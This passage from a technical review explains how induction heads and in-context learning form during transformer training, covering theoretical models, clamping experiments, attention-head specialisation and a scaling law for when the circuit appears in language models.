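Muşat and colleagues count a number as emerged once it passes one half. They prove that for large $N$, $\gamma$ always emerges first, in time proportional to $N$, followed by $\beta$ and then $\alpha$, both in time proportional to $N^2$. Doubling the context therefore makes the circuit take about four times as long to form. Solving the simplified equations gives $\alpha \approx \beta^2/2$ and emergence times of about $0.7N$ for $\gamma$, $N^2$ for $\beta$ and $1.7N^2$ for $\alpha$.

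The threshold of one half is misleadingly early, because the circuit doesn't yet work when all three numbers have passed it. With 100 pairs, the query at that point gives the correct label 0.504 per cent of its attention, up from 0.500 per cent at the start. By the same equations, the loss drops only at about $2.5N^2$. That time is still quadratic in $N$, but "emergence" in the theorem means only that the three numbers are well into their growth.

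In simulations of the three-number model, emergence times followed the predicted curve. The curve's exponent is close to the 2.25 that Zucchet and colleagues measured for the number of pairs in associative recall. That agreement could be partly accidental, because they trained four-layer transformers with Adam, which changes how plateaus scale. In language models, context length also helps predict when induction heads form, although Aoyama and colleagues find that batch size matters too.

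### Weight matrices as memories

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, had already found the same order by a different route. They treat a weight matrix as an associative memory, a table that returns one vector when given another:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\, v_j\, u_i^\top$$

If the input vectors $u_i$ are nearly orthogonal, as random vectors with many coordinates are, multiplying $W$ by $u_i$ returns the outputs $v_j$ stored with it, weighted by $c_{ij}$, and almost nothing else. An induction circuit needs three such memories. The first links each position to the one before it, the second links each token to the form in which the first layer passes it on, and the third links each retrieved token to its own logit. Muşat and colleagues later found the same three associations in the weights of their trained model.

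Bietti and colleagues trained transformers on character sequences with the statistics of Shakespeare's text, but with a few trigger characters in each sequence. Each trigger was always followed by the same character within a sequence, and that character was chosen anew for each sequence. For example, every "a" might precede "b" in one sequence and "s" in the next. A two-layer transformer with feedforward layers predicted the character after a trigger with over 99 per cent accuracy from the trigger's second occurrence on, or 95 per cent if the triggers also changed between sequences. A one-layer model reached about 55 per cent.

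To see which memory forms first, they simplified the model and froze some of its matrices for the first 300 training iterations. The attention matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had begun to learn, but the output matrix could learn its associations while attention was still uniform. This is possible because the correct character always occurs somewhere in the context, while others occur only by chance. It was also easier to learn the second attention layer before the first than the reverse. Within the first layer, the model learned early positions before later ones, presumably because the circuit only needs to find the first occurrence of each trigger.

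They then proved that three gradient steps are enough to form the circuit, one on the output matrix, then one on the second attention layer, then one on the first. The proof assumes unlimited data and training one matrix at a time in a preset order, so it shows that each part can be learned once the previous one is in place, but not that joint training would follow this order. The simplified model also keeps the embeddings and most of the value and output matrices at their random starting values, so the proof doesn't cover how those change.

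Other proofs have a similar limitation. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (2024) proves that a simplified two-layer transformer learns an induction head on Markov chains, sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it, but Muşat and colleagues describe its training as staged too. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) trains the first layer's position weights, freezes them, and then trains the second layer. Bietti and colleagues used the reverse order, so a staged proof can't show which layer would learn first if gradient descent ran without imposed stages. The analysis by Muşat and colleagues avoids this problem because it trains all three numbers together.

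### Supplying parts of the circuit from the start

Theories and checkpoints give indirect evidence about which parts delay the drop in loss, but Singh and colleagues tested this causally with their clamping method. Their model has to predict the label of the last image in inputs such as "A 0 B 1 A", where letters stand for images and numbers for labels. They used images of 50 handwritten characters and five labels, which they assigned at random in each sequence. The model has two attention layers with eight heads each, 64 dimensions and no feedforward layers.

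In an ordinary run, accuracy first settles at 50 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing among five labels. The model has learned to choose one of the two labels in its input, but not which of them is correct. This resembles the stage at which only $\gamma$ has grown, when the output copies from the context without matching. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes a similar stage on Markov chains, where models first predict tokens that are common in the context and then switch rapidly to using pairs of consecutive tokens.

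After the plateau, the loss drops as several induction heads form. Their contributions add up, since switching on the second-layer heads one by one, from strongest to weakest, lowers the loss each time. The heads also partly compensate for one another's errors. With its attention pattern set to the ideal, the strongest head made most of its copying errors on two of the five labels, and two other heads made almost none on those labels.

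In their clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues kept only the strongest second-layer head. They replaced different parts of the computation with perfect versions from the first training step and trained the rest.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Almost unchanged |
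| The first layer's complete output | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| The first layer and matching | Copying | Smooth decline without a plateau |
| Copying | The first layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues interpret the curves with a toy model that has to learn three vectors whose product matches a target. When all three are near zero, each vector's gradient is proportional to the product of the other two. Moving all three by a small amount $\varepsilon$ therefore lowers the loss by only about $\varepsilon^3$, compared with $\varepsilon^2$ for two vectors, so the loss stays on a long plateau. If two of the vectors are fixed at their final values, the third approaches its target smoothly. A plateau thus suggests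 that the part still being trained contains interacting parts, while a smooth curve suggests that it doesn't.

By this test, the circuit has three interacting parts: the first layer, matching and copying. Earlier work focused on the first two and treated copying as easy. The evidence for the first layer is less direct than for the other parts, because none of these clamps leaves it as the only part to learn, so its role has to be inferred by comparing runs with and without it. The main results held for five random initialisations.

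Supplying the previous-token attention pattern may have made so little difference because, with only two pairs, an untrained first layer already gives the preceding token a large share of its attention. In the equations of Muşat and colleagues, a perfect first layer makes $\beta$ initially grow three times faster with two pairs, but about 200 times faster with 100 pairs. The first layer could therefore be a much more serious bottleneck in long contexts than in this task.

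An experiment on language models supports this. According to Barez and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues built the previous-token head's contribution into the attention computation, so a single layer could contain the whole circuit. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and in deeper models the transition came earlier. Unlike the clamps, this change affected every head and does not separate the effect of attending to the previous token from the effect of passing on its content.

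More characters and more labels both delayed the loss drop in the full model, and clamping also showed why. More characters slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. Singh and colleagues suggest that the larger vocabularies of language models might delay induction heads in the same way, by making copying harder, but they did not test this.

Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary training run and replaced the attention pattern in each with a perfect one to measure how well the model had learned to copy. By this measure, copying improved abruptly. When the model trained with perfect attention from the start, copying improved smoothly. In the ordinary run, the copying weights were learning while attention was still poor, so the delay came from elsewhere in the circuit. Checkpoints alone would not have revealed this difference between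 copying and the other parts of the circuit.

### When layers share one residual stream

To form an induction circuit in an ordinary transformer, the second layer must learn which directions the first layer writes in. Singh and colleagues gave new networks a fully trained first layer and trained only the second. Learning was much faster when the first layer came from a network with the same initial weights as the new one than when it came from a network with different initial weights. Every trained first layer worked, but each wrote its information in different directions. The simplified 19-dimensional model of Muşat and colleagues leaves out this part of learning because each output has its own slots.

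The ordinary transformer in which Muşat and colleagues read off the weight blocks had plenty of room to keep information separate. Its residual stream had 2,048 dimensions, while the 32 tokens and 32 positions, in the four forms they can take, need at most 256. The wiring was less tidy in the 64-dimensional model of Singh and colleagues. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads. The other five first-layer heads influenced what the induction heads copied, a connection that the ideal circuit lacks. Removing those five while keeping all second-layer attention patterns unchanged lowered accuracy to 34 per cent.

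The 19-dimensional theorem depends on several of these simplifications. If the query and key matrices were separate and both started at zero, neither attention layer would learn, because each matrix's gradient has the other matrix as a factor. A feedforward layer would break the symmetry argument, because a neuron with nonzero input weights responds to a particular direction, which some rotations would change. The proof of the quadratic time has the same restrictions and adds others, such as orthogonal inputs and a query that always repeats the last item.

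The first experiment by Bietti and colleagues shows that induction heads form in models with feedforward layers, but the proofs don't establish how long that takes or how many dimensions it uses. In their simplified model, Bietti and colleagues included a linear feedforward layer, which learned the ordinary character statistics before the induction circuit was complete. The layer and the circuit later interfered with each other. The feedforward layer also received the induction head's output and apparently began to use it, and both matrices drifted slightly away from the simple memories they had learned.

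## Do attention heads divide the work from the start, or compete first?

The two heads of an induction circuit sit in different layers, so they receive different inputs. Heads in the same layer all read the same vectors and at first differ only in their random weights. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied a task that calls for several attention patterns and found that all the heads first learn the same one. They take on separate patterns later, one head at a time.

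### Three patterns for three heads

The task is a Markov chain with a long memory. Each new token depends on the 12 before it, which fall into three groups of four: the nearest, the middle and the farthest. To predict the token, a model has to average the vectors in each group, multiply each average by a fixed matrix and add the results:

$$\text{logits} = A_1\,\bar x_1 + A_2\,\bar x_2 + A_3\,\bar x_3$$

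The matrices are random and stretch every vector by a factor of 28.9 for the nearest group, 17 for the middle group and 10 for the farthest, so nearer groups have more influence.

One attention layer with three heads can solve this by giving each head its own group, but the task doesn't require that division. In a simpler case with two groups of one position each, one head could put two thirds of its attention on the first position and one third on the second, while the other head did the reverse. With the value matrices $2A_1 - A_2$ and $2A_2 - A_1$, the two outputs would still add up to exactly $A_1 x_1 + A_2 x_2$. Even so, each head ended up with its own group after training.

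| Training step | Where the three heads attend |
|---|---|
| 0 | Evenly over all available positions |
| 60 | All three mainly to the nearest group, with a little attention on the middle one |
| 300 | Two to the nearest group, one to the middle group |
| 1,000 | Each to a group of its own |

Yüksel and colleagues call the early phase competitive and the later one cooperative. In the early phase, the heads compete only in the sense that all three fit the same part of the target when one could have fitted it alone, and they do not obstruct each other.

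The heads learn positions in order of importance, not distance. When the farthest positions mattered most, the heads learned those first, and the stages were generally easier to see. The stages also appeared with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, without weight decay, and with two layers. They still appeared when every step used new sequences, so they are not a by-product of overfitting.

### What the model can predict at each stage

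To find out what the model had learned at each stage, Yüksel and colleagues trained comparison models that were limited to the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. A limit of 4 covers the nearest group, and a limit of 8 adds the middle one. They then measured how far the full model's predictions were from each comparison model's, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

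During training, the full model first came close to the 4-token model, then moved away from it towards the 8-token model, and finally towards the 12-token model. Exact formulas that use only the first one, two or three groups gave the same result. So at each stage, the model learns both where to attend and which matrix to apply there. If all the attention patterns had formed before the matrices, the full model would not have passed so close to the models with shorter contexts.

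With less training data, the model completed fewer stages before its loss on new sequences stopped improving, and at that point it resembled a model with a shorter context. When trained on only 600 sequences, it gave the third group very little attention, even after it had started to fit noise in the training set. Yüksel and colleagues suggest that stopping training early selects a context length that suits the amount of data.

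### Why the heads start together

In a stripped-down model, the heads separate because their attention weights start at different random values, drawn from between $-u$ and $u$. The model has no feedforward layer, normalisation or residual connections, and its value matrices start at zero. A smaller $u$ made learning slower. With $u = 0$, the model learned one pattern and then stopped improving.

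Attention heads that start identical receive identical gradients, so they stay identical, and together they can do no more than one head with a larger output. Heads therefore need random differences to specialise, but these differences do not make them specialise immediately.

The number of stages also depends on how unequal the groups are. When each matrix was 1.5 times as large as the next, the loss fell in three distinct stages. At a ratio of 1.3, the stages began to merge. When all three matrices were equally large, there were only two stages. Random differences determined which group the model learned first, and it then learned the other two at the same time.

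### From one saddle point to the next

To explain the stages, Yüksel and colleagues analyse a regression version of the task, in which each group is a single position and attention depends only on position. If head $k$ gives position $j$ the weight $s_{k,j}$ and has the value matrix $V_k$, the whole layer multiplies the token at position $j$ by $\sum_k s_{k,j}V_k$. It should multiply it by $A_j$, which is zero for irrelevant positions. Apart from unavoidable noise, the loss is

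$$\mathcal{L} = \frac12 \sum_{j=1}^{T} \Big\lVert A_j - \sum_{k=1}^{h} s_{k,j}\,V_k \Big\rVert^2$$

The simulation has three heads and 40 positions, and the three relevant matrices have sizes 2.89, 1.7 and 1. The value matrices start at zero, so the sum in the loss starts at $2.89^2 + 1.7^2 + 1^2 = 12.24$.

As in single-location regression, the value matrices move first. Attention is almost uniform at this point, so every value matrix moves towards the same mixture of the three targets. The push on the attention to each position then grows with the square of the size of that position's matrix, so position 1 gets almost three times the push of position 2. All the heads receive this push because the remaining error is the same for all of them.

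If the heads are exactly equal and already favour position 1, each converges to attending only to position 1, with value matrix $A_1/3$. The error at position 1 is then zero, and the sum has fallen to 3.89. The gradient is also zero, because softmax no longer responds to small changes in the scores and the value matrices receive input only from position 1. This state is a saddle point, since reassigning one head to position 2 would reduce the sum to 1. A second saddle point follows when one head attends to position 2 and the others still share position 1. The sum reaches zero once each position has its own head.

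These saddles lie at infinitely large attention scores, so training can only pass near them. How long the heads stay together depends on their initial differences. Yüksel and colleagues prove that heads starting within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of each other stay close for at least a time proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, so making the initial differences a hundred times smaller adds a fixed amount to this guaranteed time.

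The theory also predicts how one head separates from the others. Near the first saddle, a head's value matrix changes faster than its attention. A head with a little attention on position 2 begins to learn $A_2$ while still attending mostly to position 1, so it wrongly applies part of $A_2$ to the token at position 1. The other heads learn to cancel this error. If the separating head still has 80 per cent of its attention on position 1 and has learned $A_2$ in full, the value matrix of each of the other two heads must contribute $-0.4\,A_2$. This correction shrinks to zero as the separating head's attention moves to position 2.

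These temporary negative components appeared in both the simulation and the stripped-down transformer trained on the original task. They are stronger evidence for the theory than the stages in the loss, which many other mechanisms could produce. However, the proofs treat each stage separately, starting from an idealised state near the previous saddle, and no single theorem covers training from random weights to the final division of labour. The proof that the departing head reaches position 2 also assumes that the other heads adjust much faster and that the departing head does not return to position 1.

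Heads divide the work early in some tasks but not in others. In the in-context linear regression studied by He, Pan and colleagues, positive and negative solutions were equally good, so the heads divided early according to their random starting weights. In the Markov chain task, one pattern lowers the loss more than any other, and all the heads move towards it.

### Simple predictions before induction

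A transformer can also learn whole strategies one after another. *How Transformers Get Rich*, by Wang, E and colleagues (2024), analyses a two-layer transformer whose target has two parts. One is a 4-gram rule, which predicts the next token from the three most recent ones, and the other requires an induction head. The model first learns some of the 4-gram rule. Its progress on induction then stalls until the induction head forms abruptly, after which both parts converge.

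Wang and colleagues give two reasons for this order. The output depends on some attention parameters only through higher-order terms, which are tiny while the weights are small. Each part's share of the target also affects how fast the model learns it. Here the model needs both strategies because they solve different parts of the problem. But when two strategies can answer the same question, learning one weakens the training signal for the other.

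### An invariant manifold for induction tasks

Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) study that kind of competition in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. They extend their earlier symmetry argument for induction heads to a broader class of tasks, in which the input is a list of short blocks of tokens and the model has to complete the last block. The class includes associative recall and tasks in which the model must follow a chain of associations from one pair to the next.

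Some tokens also have a fixed partner, and the model can store this association in its weights. Swapping whole pairs of partners does not change the data distribution, and neither does shifting the blocks by random distances. The average gradient therefore cannot depend on which tokens or absolute positions occur. For blocks of two tokens, this leaves four elementary comparisons: a token with itself, a token with its partner, a position with itself, and a position with the one before it.

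In a two-layer model with one head per layer, the first layer has these four options. The second layer has 16, because its query and key can each use either the original input or what the first head retrieved. The output layer has eight. Together, these options define a 28-dimensional region of weight space. Musat and colleagues prove that if the weights start in this region, training keeps them there, which makes the region an invariant manifold.

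The proof does not establish whether training reaches the manifold from outside, and random initial weights almost never lie on it. Musat and colleagues acknowledge this and show only by experiment that the weights of trained models become aligned with the manifold. The theorem also assumes gradients averaged over all possible data, orthogonal embeddings, merged query and key matrices, and fixed value and output matrices.

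In Musat and colleagues' main experiment, only four of the 28 numbers grew appreciably. Three form the induction circuit. The fourth, $\delta$, maps the current token directly to its stored partner and so represents in-weights learning. To check this reading, they removed everything else from the trained model and tested it once with the answer available only in the context, and once with the answer absent from the context, so that the model had to use a stored association.

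| Parts kept | Accuracy using the context | Accuracy using stored associations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Induction circuit only | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| $\delta$ only | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Keeping only two of the three induction numbers gave a score of at most 0.05 on the first test. The whole model scored low on the second test, even though $\delta$ alone almost solved it. Presumably the induction circuit keeps promoting tokens from the context, which are all wrong in this test, and this outweighs the stored association.

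### How the data decide between context and memory

Musat and colleagues derive how much a stored association slows the induction circuit. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries with rare tokens, for which the model has no stored partner. Let $f_v$ be the share of common queries whose answer in this context differs from the usual one, as when "Alan" precedes a surname other than "Turing". Once the model has learned the stored associations, the gradient for the induction circuit shrinks to approximately this fraction of its former size:

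$$f_r + (1-f_r)\,f_v$$

The formula counts the queries that the model cannot answer from memory. The model already answers the other queries correctly, so they no longer produce the error that would drive the induction circuit to form.

| Rare queries | Common queries with an unusual answer | Gradient left for the induction circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 28% |
| 50% | 20% | 60% |
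| 90% | 0% | 90% |

Repetition has the opposite effect, because if the relevant pair occurs $b$ times among many unrelated blocks, the gradient for the induction circuit is about $b$ times as large. This agrees with the shorter plateaus that Zucchet and colleagues found when they repeated the relevant token within a sequence.

In the main experiment, $\delta$ levelled off well before the induction circuit had grown much. This confirms the order but barely tests the predicted delay, because tokens were rare with a probability of 0.9, so by the formula the induction circuit kept at least 90 per cent of its gradient. The circuit's slow start must have come mostly from its three parts depending on one another. $\delta$ is a single number that lowers the loss without needing another part to form first.

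### Initial weights and the winning circuit

Several circuits can also compete to carry out the same strategy. In a model with three layers and one head per layer, an induction circuit can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied the initial values of two weights and recorded which circuit won. One weight, $\beta$, sets how strongly layer 2 matches tokens that layer 1 retrieved, and the other, $\beta''$, sets how strongly layer 3 matches tokens that layer 2 retrieved.

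| Circuit | Weight that belongs to it | Initial weights that favoured it |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 and 2 | $\beta$ | Large $\beta$ and large $\beta''$ |
| Layers 1 and 3 | Neither | Larger $\beta$ |
| Layers 2 and 3 | $\beta''$ | Large $\beta''$ |

Only the last row fits the simple rule that a circuit wins if its parts start out large. Musat and colleagues attribute the other results to overlap between the circuits. The first two circuits need layer 1 to attend to the previous token. A large $\beta$ pushes layer 1 to learn this, and the circuit in layers 1 and 3 can then use the result. The third circuit uses layers 2 and 3 differently, so it interferes with the other two. A large $\beta''$ may help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 indirectly, by strengthening the third circuit, which then hinders the one in layers 1 and 3.

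The boundaries between winners fit this account. They were sharp between the third circuit and each of the others, but gradual between the two that share layer 1. The account is still an interpretation of the plots. Musat and colleagues support it with training curves from 12 random seeds, but they did not test it by blocking one circuit during training.

### When one circuit replaces another

In the Markov chain, each stage added a pattern and kept the earlier ones. *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup in which the same heads switch from one pattern to another. The model sees four items with their labels and must label a fifth. Three tasks assign labels to the 64 items in different ways, and all the examples in a sequence come from the same task. The fifth item is not among the first four, so copying a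 label from the context is not enough. The model must infer the task from the examples and recall the fifth item's label in that task.

With two attention layers of one head each, followed by a feedforward classifier, accuracy rose in three jumps.

| Phase | First layer | Second layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The new item attends to itself | The new item attends to itself | 30–40% |
| 2 | The new item attends to the labels | The new item attends to itself | About 75% |
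| 3 | Each label attends to its item | The new item attends to the labels | 100% |

In the first phase, the model does not use the examples, so it cannot identify which of the three tasks applies. In the last phase, the first layer combines each item with its label, much as a previous-token head does, and the second layer uses these combinations to identify the task.

The middle phase is less obvious, because the model uses the labels without knowing which items they belong to. Minegishi and colleagues explain the gain with a simpler version that has two tasks, a different label for every item and no repeated items. The new item then has two possible labels. If one of them already appears in the context, it belongs to another item and cannot be the answer. With $K$ items and four examples, this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, and the model has to guess otherwise. Its accuracy is therefore

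$$\frac12 + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

which is 79 per cent for 8 items but only 56 per cent for 32. The 75 per cent in the main experiment needs a further explanation. There, 64 items share 32 labels, so some labels are probably more common in one task than in another and give away which task applies.

Minegishi and colleagues connect this phase to earlier reports that language models still benefit from examples with randomly assigned labels. A circuit that reads only the labels would have this effect, but they did not identify one in a language model. In small models with several heads per layer, they found that different heads could form different circuits in parallel. Accuracy then rose more smoothly, although the attention measures still changed abruptly.

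### Why in-context learning can fade

Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that in-context learning may appear during training and later disappear, even though the loss keeps falling. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) investigate the strategy that replaces it, a hybrid they call context-constrained in-weights learning. The model has stored which label goes with which image, but it uses that knowledge to pick a label that is present in the context.

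This strategy develops slowly and eventually displaces in-context learning, but it also helps in-context learning form. The two share parts of their circuits, and in this setting in-context learning could not emerge quickly without the parts the slower strategy was building. The term "coopetition" refers to this mixture of cooperation and competition. A small mathematical model reproduces the early rise of in-context learning and its later decline.

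Musat and colleagues observed the reverse order, with the stored association coming first. Their model had only 16 common tokens to memorise, and one growing number was enough to store all the pairs. Which strategy appears first therefore depends on how quickly the model can learn each one, while the strategy that remains depends on which one training favours in the long run.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* tests this distinction by changing the data. When the context and query contained the same image of a character, the hybrid strategy lost its long-run advantage and in-context learning persisted. This is likely because identical images are easier to match than two drawings of the same character. Once matching through the context leaves almost no error, little gradient remains to strengthen a competing strategy.

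## What decides when an induction circuit forms in a language model?

Researchers designed the tasks described so far to require an induction circuit or something close to it. Language models trained on ordinary web text also form induction heads, early and within a short stretch of training. Olsson and colleagues found this in 2022 by following 34 transformers through training, from one-layer models to one with 13 billion parameters.

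### A bump in the loss

The models' in-context learning score is the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token of a text. It stayed below 0.15 nats for about the first 2.5 billion training tokens, then reached about 0.4 nats by 5 billion. At that score, a model gives the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The score stayed at that level for the rest of training and was nearly the same in models of every size. Larger models predict better throughout a text, but they gain most of that advantage within the first ten tokens.

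In the same window, the prefix-matching scores of some heads jumped and the training loss showed a bump, the only part of the loss curve that was not convex. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, had no bump and never developed much in-context learning.

Individual predictions also changed as an induction head would change them. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the model became much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

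To test whether induction heads cause the gain in in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues used the altered architecture that lets a single layer hold the whole circuit. Its "smeared key" mixes each position's key with the previous one:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha_h)\, k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha_h)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

Each head $h$ learns one extra number, $\alpha_h$, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a proportion between 0 and 1. With this change, in-context learning appears in one-layer models and appears earlier in deeper ones, which supports a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning in small models. Olsson and colleagues rate the result as weak evidence for large models, where induction heads might be only part of the mechanism.

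The study could not explain why the change came after billions of tokens rather than millions. All models trained on the same dataset saw the text in the same order, and the small models all used the same context length. In those small models, the change came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, and the learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion.

### A law for the onset

To find out what determines when induction circuits form, Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on 1 billion tokens of English web text. Most had two layers and 50 million parameters. One series varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences, with a context of 1,024 tokens. Another varied the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens, with 16 sequences per batch. For each run, they fitted three straight segments to the best head's prefix-matching curve and defined the onset as the point where the first segment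 meets the second.

They then added models with 125 and 350 million parameters and six public Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. Across the 35 models in which they located an onset, the number of updates $U$ and the number of tokens $N$ at that point followed

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad N = U B C = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ the number of tokens in a sequence. The table applies the law to a small training run and to Pythia's settings.

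| Batch size | Context | Tokens per update | Updates to onset | Tokens to onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 16,384 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 1,024 | 2,048 | 2.1 million | 390 | 0.82 billion |

The second run needs about a seventh of the updates but eighteen times as many tokens. Larger batches give a more accurate gradient at each step, but the accuracy grows more slowly than the batch size.

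Predicted and observed token counts correlate at 0.986. This somewhat overstates the law's accuracy, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by $BC$, which is known before training starts and varies enormously between runs. In a harder test, predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the law explained between 77 and 93 per cent of the variation. Aoyama and colleagues also repeated six settings with three random seeds each, and the averages can be compared directly with the law.

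| Batch size | Context | Updates predicted | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The power law predicted that doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens would cut the number of updates needed to form the circuit by 35 per cent, but the reduction was only 11 per cent. It predicted a 40 per cent reduction from quadrupling the batch from 128 to 512, and the actual reduction was 16 per cent. The benefit of more tokens per update levels off, which a power law cannot represent.

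Model size had no detectable effect on the onset. The estimated effect is almost exactly zero ($p = 0.966$), but the confidence interval still allows a hundredfold increase in model size to shift the onset by a factor of about 1.8 in either direction. All the models above 350 million parameters are Pythia models with the same batch and context size, so nobody has tested whether the two exponents hold for large models.

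The law also omits the learning rate, which was the same in all of Aoyama and colleagues' own runs, and this may matter when the law is applied elsewhere. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about a million tokens per update, in sequences of 8,192. For these settings the law predicts an onset just below 0.4 billion tokens, well before the change Olsson and colleagues observed. Their sequences were longer than any used to fit the law, and at 0.4 billion tokens their learning rate had risen to only about a quarter of its peak.

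### Onset and slope

Induction heads can start forming late in training, form slowly, or both, and Aoyama and colleagues found that these two delays have different causes. Changing the batch size shifted the onset but had no clear effect on how steeply the prefix-matching score then rose. With a longer context, the onset came after fewer updates and the rise was steeper. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

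A longer context adds tokens to each update and also leaves more room for word pairs to repeat. To separate these effects, Aoyama and colleagues fixed the batch and context size and selected natural 64-token passages to vary the share that contained at least one repeated pair. More repetition made the rise steeper but did not significantly change its onset. They conclude that tokens per update set the onset and repetition sets the slope. The evidence on onset is weaker, because runs with more repetition did tend to start earlier (a rank correlation of −0.64), and there were too few runs to tell whether this was chance.

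Earlier results on small tasks seem to contradict the law. In the simplified model of Muşat and colleagues, the time to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length, and longer sequences also lengthened the plateau in single-location regression. Each sequence in those tasks contains one question, so extra tokens only make the right token harder to find. A language model makes a prediction at every position, so extra tokens also provide more training signal. In the range that Aoyama and colleagues fitted, this benefit outweighs the harder search. But in a series with contexts up to 4,096 tokens, the onset appeared to come later again at the longest contexts. They suggest that the harder search had begun to outweigh the extra signal, though they describe this as only a plausible explanation.

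### How much repetition the text needs

An induction head helps only if tokens recur and the same tokens follow them again. Aoyama and colleagues measure these two conditions separately. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that have the same next token as before. In A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Of these four, only A and E have the same next token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

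They generated text from the word-pair statistics of web pages, imposed chosen values of frequency and reliability on the second half of every 64-token sequence, and trained 60 models. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. When the reliability was 0.1, no induction heads formed even if nine tokens in ten had occurred before, which makes sense because copying would then have been wrong nine times out of ten. At a frequency of 0.1, they formed once the reliability reached 0.3. A formula fitted to the results puts the boundary, where the best head reaches a prefix-matching score of one half, at

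$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

Aoyama and colleagues also report both quantities for the web text in their first experiment, so readers can check the formula against natural data.

| Context | Frequency in web text | Reliability in web text | Reliability required by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| 1,024 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 2,048 | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

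Web text falls short at all three lengths, most clearly at 64 tokens, yet models trained on it formed induction heads at every length. This is probably because natural repetition is uneven. Reliability varies between 64-token passages by more than its average. Within a passage, a repeated surname is much more likely than a repeated "the" to be followed by the same word as before. The generated text gave every repeated token the same chance, a simplification that Aoyama and colleagues acknowledge. A small share of very repetitive passages may be enough to form the circuit even if the average passage would not be.

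Other properties of the data mattered only close to the boundary. A further experiment trained models on fully artificial languages. Every language in which the current token influences the next one led to induction heads when frequency and reliability were both 0.9, and none did when both were 0.1. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed for only one language, which had a few very common tokens and many rare ones, as human languages do, and whose tokens fell into categories that behave alike. Models trained on languages in which each token was independent of the one before it never reached a high prefix-matching score. With heavy repetition, some of their heads still raised the logit of the correct token, so a different mechanism for copying may exist.

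### An early onset and a good model

Models that form induction heads earlier do not always reach a lower loss. Aoyama and colleagues compared the final validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) of models trained on the same 1 billion tokens. They tested every model on 64 tokens at a time to avoid favouring those with long contexts. With the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, raising the batch size from 4 to 64 made induction heads form earlier and lowered the final loss. Larger batches made them form slightly earlier still, but the final loss went up. In the series that varied the context size, the loss followed a similar V shape.

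The number of updates explains much of this. At a batch size of 512, a billion tokens provide only about 1,900 updates. The induction heads appear after about 810, which is early by update count but more than 40 per cent of the way through the data. That leaves about 1,100 updates for everything else. At a batch size of 64, the model would get about 15,000 updates in total. Early onset is therefore a sign that each update is informative, but it stops being a good sign when the batches are so large that the run has too few updates overall.

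### Tracing a head back to its training examples

Averages over a dataset cannot identify the passages that build a circuit. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimate this passage by passage. They retrained the four smallest Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and saved checkpoints often enough to follow the strongest induction head as it formed. For each training example $z$ they then computed an influence score:

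$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(z)$$

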